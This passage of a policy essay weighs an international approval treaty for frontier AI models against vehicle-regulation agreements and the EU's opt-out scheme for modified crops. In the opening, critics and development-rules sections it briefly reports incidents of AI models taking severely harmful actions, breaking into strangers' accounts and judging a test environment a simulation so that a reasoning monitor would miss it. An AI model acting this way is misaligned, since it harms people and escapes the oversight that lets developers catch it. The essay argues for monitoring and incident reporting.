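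The treaty's deadlines also start only when somebody notices the problem. Anthropic's case involving Opus 4.6 happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the case, and it then searched about 481 million. The authorities in C would have far fewer records to search.

A treaty on models could set much shorter deadlines. Three months is reasonable for a factory that has to redesign a lamp, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can change a filter for every user within days. A carmaker cannot change parts already on the road that quickly. Anthropic found that the filters on its Fable 5 model would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth, but safeguards might not always be reliable. A monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it would have concluded from that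 reasoning that the environment was a simulation.

Writing the initial rule takes the longest. Sidley estimates that drafting the global rules on automated driving took roughly ten years, and Canada's representative also said the work began a decade ago, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). At the same meeting, the carmakers' association OICA praised the drafters for finishing "in a short time". UN News notes that the rules arrived a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed to come true. Because driverless cars were also late, the delay in the rules may have done little harm, but nobody can count on AI models being late.

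The vehicle forum can work faster once a framework exists. In June 2026 it amended roughly 90 Regulations in one session to fit vehicles that may have no driver controls. A similar body for AI could write the general duties first and add tests as new dangers became clear.

### What supporters can say for it

Much of the case for the arrangement is that it would benefit countries that will never test a frontier model. Australia belongs to the 1958 Agreement but issues no approvals. Its representative told the UN group on automated vehicles in January 2026 that the forum had let Australia take part in and influence the work. A small country with no AI institute could likewise vote on the tests and ask to see the results. Without a treaty, it would probably use the same models anyway, with no say in how anyone tested them. Most governments cannot realistically run their own tests, so they would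 have to rely on foreign tests or go without.

A treaty that leaves use to each country and covers only a few agreed dangers would also be easier to sign.

Companies would also gain, because they would prepare one file for many markets. According to UN News, UNECE promises "clarity for manufacturers, confidence for consumers" from its rules on automated driving, but that confidence is a benefit only if the approval is trustworthy.

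### What critics can say against it

An approval can reassure people more than it should. The motoring federation FIA described the new driving rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology". Frontier models give more reason for that caution. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as it later found. It had never run a hacking exercise that gave the model mixed signals about whether its surroundings were real and that could not be solved within the permitted bounds. An official examiner would probably not have thought to run one either.

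Even with the right test, an examiner would have to decide what counts as a pass. In a reconstruction of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well its set-up predicts real behaviour. The newer models did better, but an authority that approved them as safe might still be wrong.

Supporters can answer that a certificate should list the dangers it covers. This would help officials who read it, but not a patient who hears only that the model is approved. A more specific name than "approved", perhaps "weapons and hacking test", would help the patient.

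International approval could also leave every country relying on the least careful authority. In vehicle regulation, the main danger was that an authority would go easy on its own country's manufacturers. This problem would be more concentrated in AI because a few countries host nearly all the leading developers. A country that doubted an American approval could hardly send the developer to another authority for a second opinion. Outside audits and joint tests would reduce the problem, but only if the home government let in testers from other countries and published their findings.

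The design of the treaty can partly answer the objection about speed. Under the 1958 Agreement, a single country can block an amendment to the treaty by objecting within nine months, and an amendment that no country blocks takes another three months to take effect. A treaty on AI models should therefore contain only lasting duties, such as reporting dangers and sharing evidence, and leave the tests to a technical body that could change them within weeks. Governments would have to trust that body more than they trust WP.29, whose rules they can reject one by one.

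The remaining objection is that approval could put pressure on countries to admit a model. A government that has accepted the test may struggle to justify keeping the model out, especially to a larger trading partner. The usual reply is that each country can restrict how people use the model. Europe has tried this approach with another contested technology.

### Did opt-outs calm the fight over modified crops?

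The EU assesses a genetically modified crop once for all its members. Its food safety agency, EFSA, examines the risks, and the European Commission authorises the crop if enough member states vote in favour. If there is no majority for or against, the Commission decides itself. Until 2015 a government could ban growing an authorised crop only on narrow grounds, such as new evidence of danger.

*Impacts of the EU GMO regulatory framework for plant genome editing* lists nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, that effectively banned MON 810, an insect-resistant maize from Monsanto. Some governments banned crops without evidence that they were unsafe, according to *Legislation governing genetically modified and genome‐edited crops in Europe*. In 2006, the World Trade Organization ruled against the EU's position.

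The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) gave these governments a lawful way to stop a crop from being grown on their territory. A country can ask, without giving reasons, for its territory to be left out of the crop's authorisation. If the company does not object within 30 days, the exclusion takes effect. Otherwise the country can still ban growing the crop, but it must give grounds such as land use, farming policy or social and economic effects, and send its draft to the Commission 75 days beforehand. It may not dispute EFSA's risk assessment, and it cannot stop imports.

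Nineteen countries asked for an exemption from MON 810 within the six months allowed, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/321* (2016). Belgium asked only for Wallonia, and the United Kingdom for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Monsanto did not object to any of the requests.

An Italian farmer planted the maize despite the ban. The authorities fined him and ordered him to destroy the plants, and he went to court. In February 2026 the judges upheld the procedure and Italy's ban (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified organisms*, 2026). A government does not have to justify a ban if the company has tacitly agreed to it. The ban also did not restrict trade, because companies could still import products containing the maize and people could still buy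 them. In the motorcycle-trailer case, the same court had counted lost demand as a barrier to trade. The cases may differ because maize has many uses besides planting, whereas a motorcycle trailer has only one use.

So the opt-out mostly settled who could grow which crops. A hopeful 2015 article in The Conversation had argued that it would also move the politics of modified crops away from "trench warfare". But Smart, Blum and Wesseler (2015) found in *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* that a government's vote depended mostly on its country, while a crop's characteristics and intended use played no apparent role. They predicted that opt-outs would not produce the required majority.

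They were right, at least in the early votes. In January 2017 the member states failed to reach a qualified majority for or against renewing MON 810 and authorising two other kinds of maize. Nineteen countries had already excluded all or part of their territory from growing the three, according to CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* (2017). In March, sixteen countries voted against the two new kinds and six in favour, by the count of Greens/EFA, a group in the European Parliament that opposes these crops. The EU then had 28 members, so at least seven of the sixteen had already excluded the crops from some or all of their own land and still voted against authorising them for the rest of the EU. The votes against were not enough to block the crops, and the decision went back to the Commission, according to DW's *EU nations vote against GM crops* (2017).

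*Controversy first* (2019), a study of the directive, judged it "only partially successful" as of 2018. MON 810 is still the only genetically modified crop that farmers may grow in the EU, according to the German authority BVL.

Imports of GM crops remain contentious, and EU countries cannot opt out of them. The Commission proposed an opt-out for GM food and animal feed in April 2015. The member of Parliament reporting on the proposal feared it would harm the EU's internal market and make its farmers less competitive, according to *The history of GM crops in Italy*. Parliament rejected the proposal that October (AFP, *EU lawmakers throw out GMO compromise law*, 2015).

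The European Commission (2025) approved four crops for import that December because the member states had again reached no majority for or against, and the law required it to decide. The same happened with another maize in 2026, and Parliament objected that July in *Genetically modified maize NK603 × T25* (European Parliament, 2026). Parliament had passed 36 such objections in one five-year term, 38 in the next, and 24 so far in the current one.

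Experience with GM crops suggests that a government allowed to ban a use at home will stop inventing safety reasons for doing so, but it gives little reason to expect that government to vote for international approval. A government that keeps AI out of its schools might still vote against approving a model internationally because its voters dislike the technology wherever people use it.

The comparison also has limits. Monsanto lost little by staying silent, since many of these countries had already banned its maize. A frontier developer shut out of German hospitals would lose much more, so it would probably object and force Germany to defend its reasons. The directive also requires countries that allow a crop to take measures near their borders to keep it from contaminating neighbouring countries where it is banned, unless geography makes this unnecessary. Border measures like these would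 not protect a country from a cyberattack.

EU lawmakers have since narrowed the opt-out. New rules on gene-edited plants, which should apply from mid-2028, let countries refuse cultivation only for Category 2 plants, according to IP Helpdesk (2026). These plants have more extensive genetic changes and still need a risk assessment. Category 1 plants, whose changes could have come from ordinary breeding, need no such assessment and allow no opt-out, according to Wikifarmer's *EU adopts new genomic technique rules, splitting gene-edited plants into two categories*. A treaty on AI models could likewise let countries refuse only the most capable ones, for which governments are least likely to trust a common test.

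### Changing the arrangement

The 1958 Agreement lets countries refuse exemptions for new technology, and a country that refuses one can accept it later by sending another notice. If the same applied to AI models, C could refuse one without leaving the rule and waiting a year. This would be a simple way to address the worry about pressure, and it would probably bring in countries that would otherwise stay out. Some governments would refuse models to protect local companies, so they should at least have to publish their reasons. But refusing a model would not protect C's waterworks, because the attackers are in B.

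**A minimum standard.** The 1998 Agreement lets governments keep or adopt stricter rules than the global ones, so the global rules are a minimum, as Sidley notes. Under the 1958 Agreement, meeting the common rule is enough. If a treaty on models set only a minimum, C could require its own test of insulin advice in its own language. Developers would lose some of the benefit of a single test, but they would lose less if countries added tests only for dangers that the common test left out.

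C's right to set stricter rules does little against dangers that cross borders. C needs a high minimum that B cannot decline. The treaty could therefore let countries opt out of any rule except those on a short list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons and attacks on vital services. The list would have to be short because governments would find it harder to sign than anything in the vehicle treaty. A strict rule in a large market might also improve models elsewhere if developers didn't make separate versions, but Tesla's changes for Europe suggest that software companies can do so easily.

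**Rules on development and internal use.** Neither of the other changes would have covered the research model that broke into strangers' accounts. A third set of rules, alongside those on approval and use, would apply to a developer as soon as it starts training or testing a dangerous model. These rules could require secure storage of the weights, isolated test environments, monitoring of models used inside the company, and prompt incident reports. The country where the developer works would enforce them.

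The new driving rules partly address this, since they require audits of a manufacturer's safety management throughout a system's life. But they apply only to manufacturers that want to sell a vehicle.

Anthropic has adopted some of these measures itself. It has set conditions that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards, and it has given METR at least eight weeks to investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. Other companies may do less. A binding rule would also help outsiders judge the cases that companies disclose, because they currently cannot tell whether a developer that reports no incidents had none or did not look for them.

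Developers might move to a country without such rules, or their governments might refuse to let foreigners inspect their most secret work. Moving a leading laboratory would be expensive, so secrecy is probably the bigger obstacle. Secrecy is also a reason to start with only the few countries where these companies train their models. Those countries could agree on the layer among themselves and would only have to warn other countries when something goes wrong.

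The approval layer would give the other countries some leverage. Vehicle authorities refuse to approve a good headlamp if the factory's controls are poor, and an AI authority could similarly refuse a good model from a developer that had lost control of an earlier one or kept quiet about an incident. This would work best if the refusing country had a large market, because a small country's refusal would mostly deprive its own hospitals and schools of the model.
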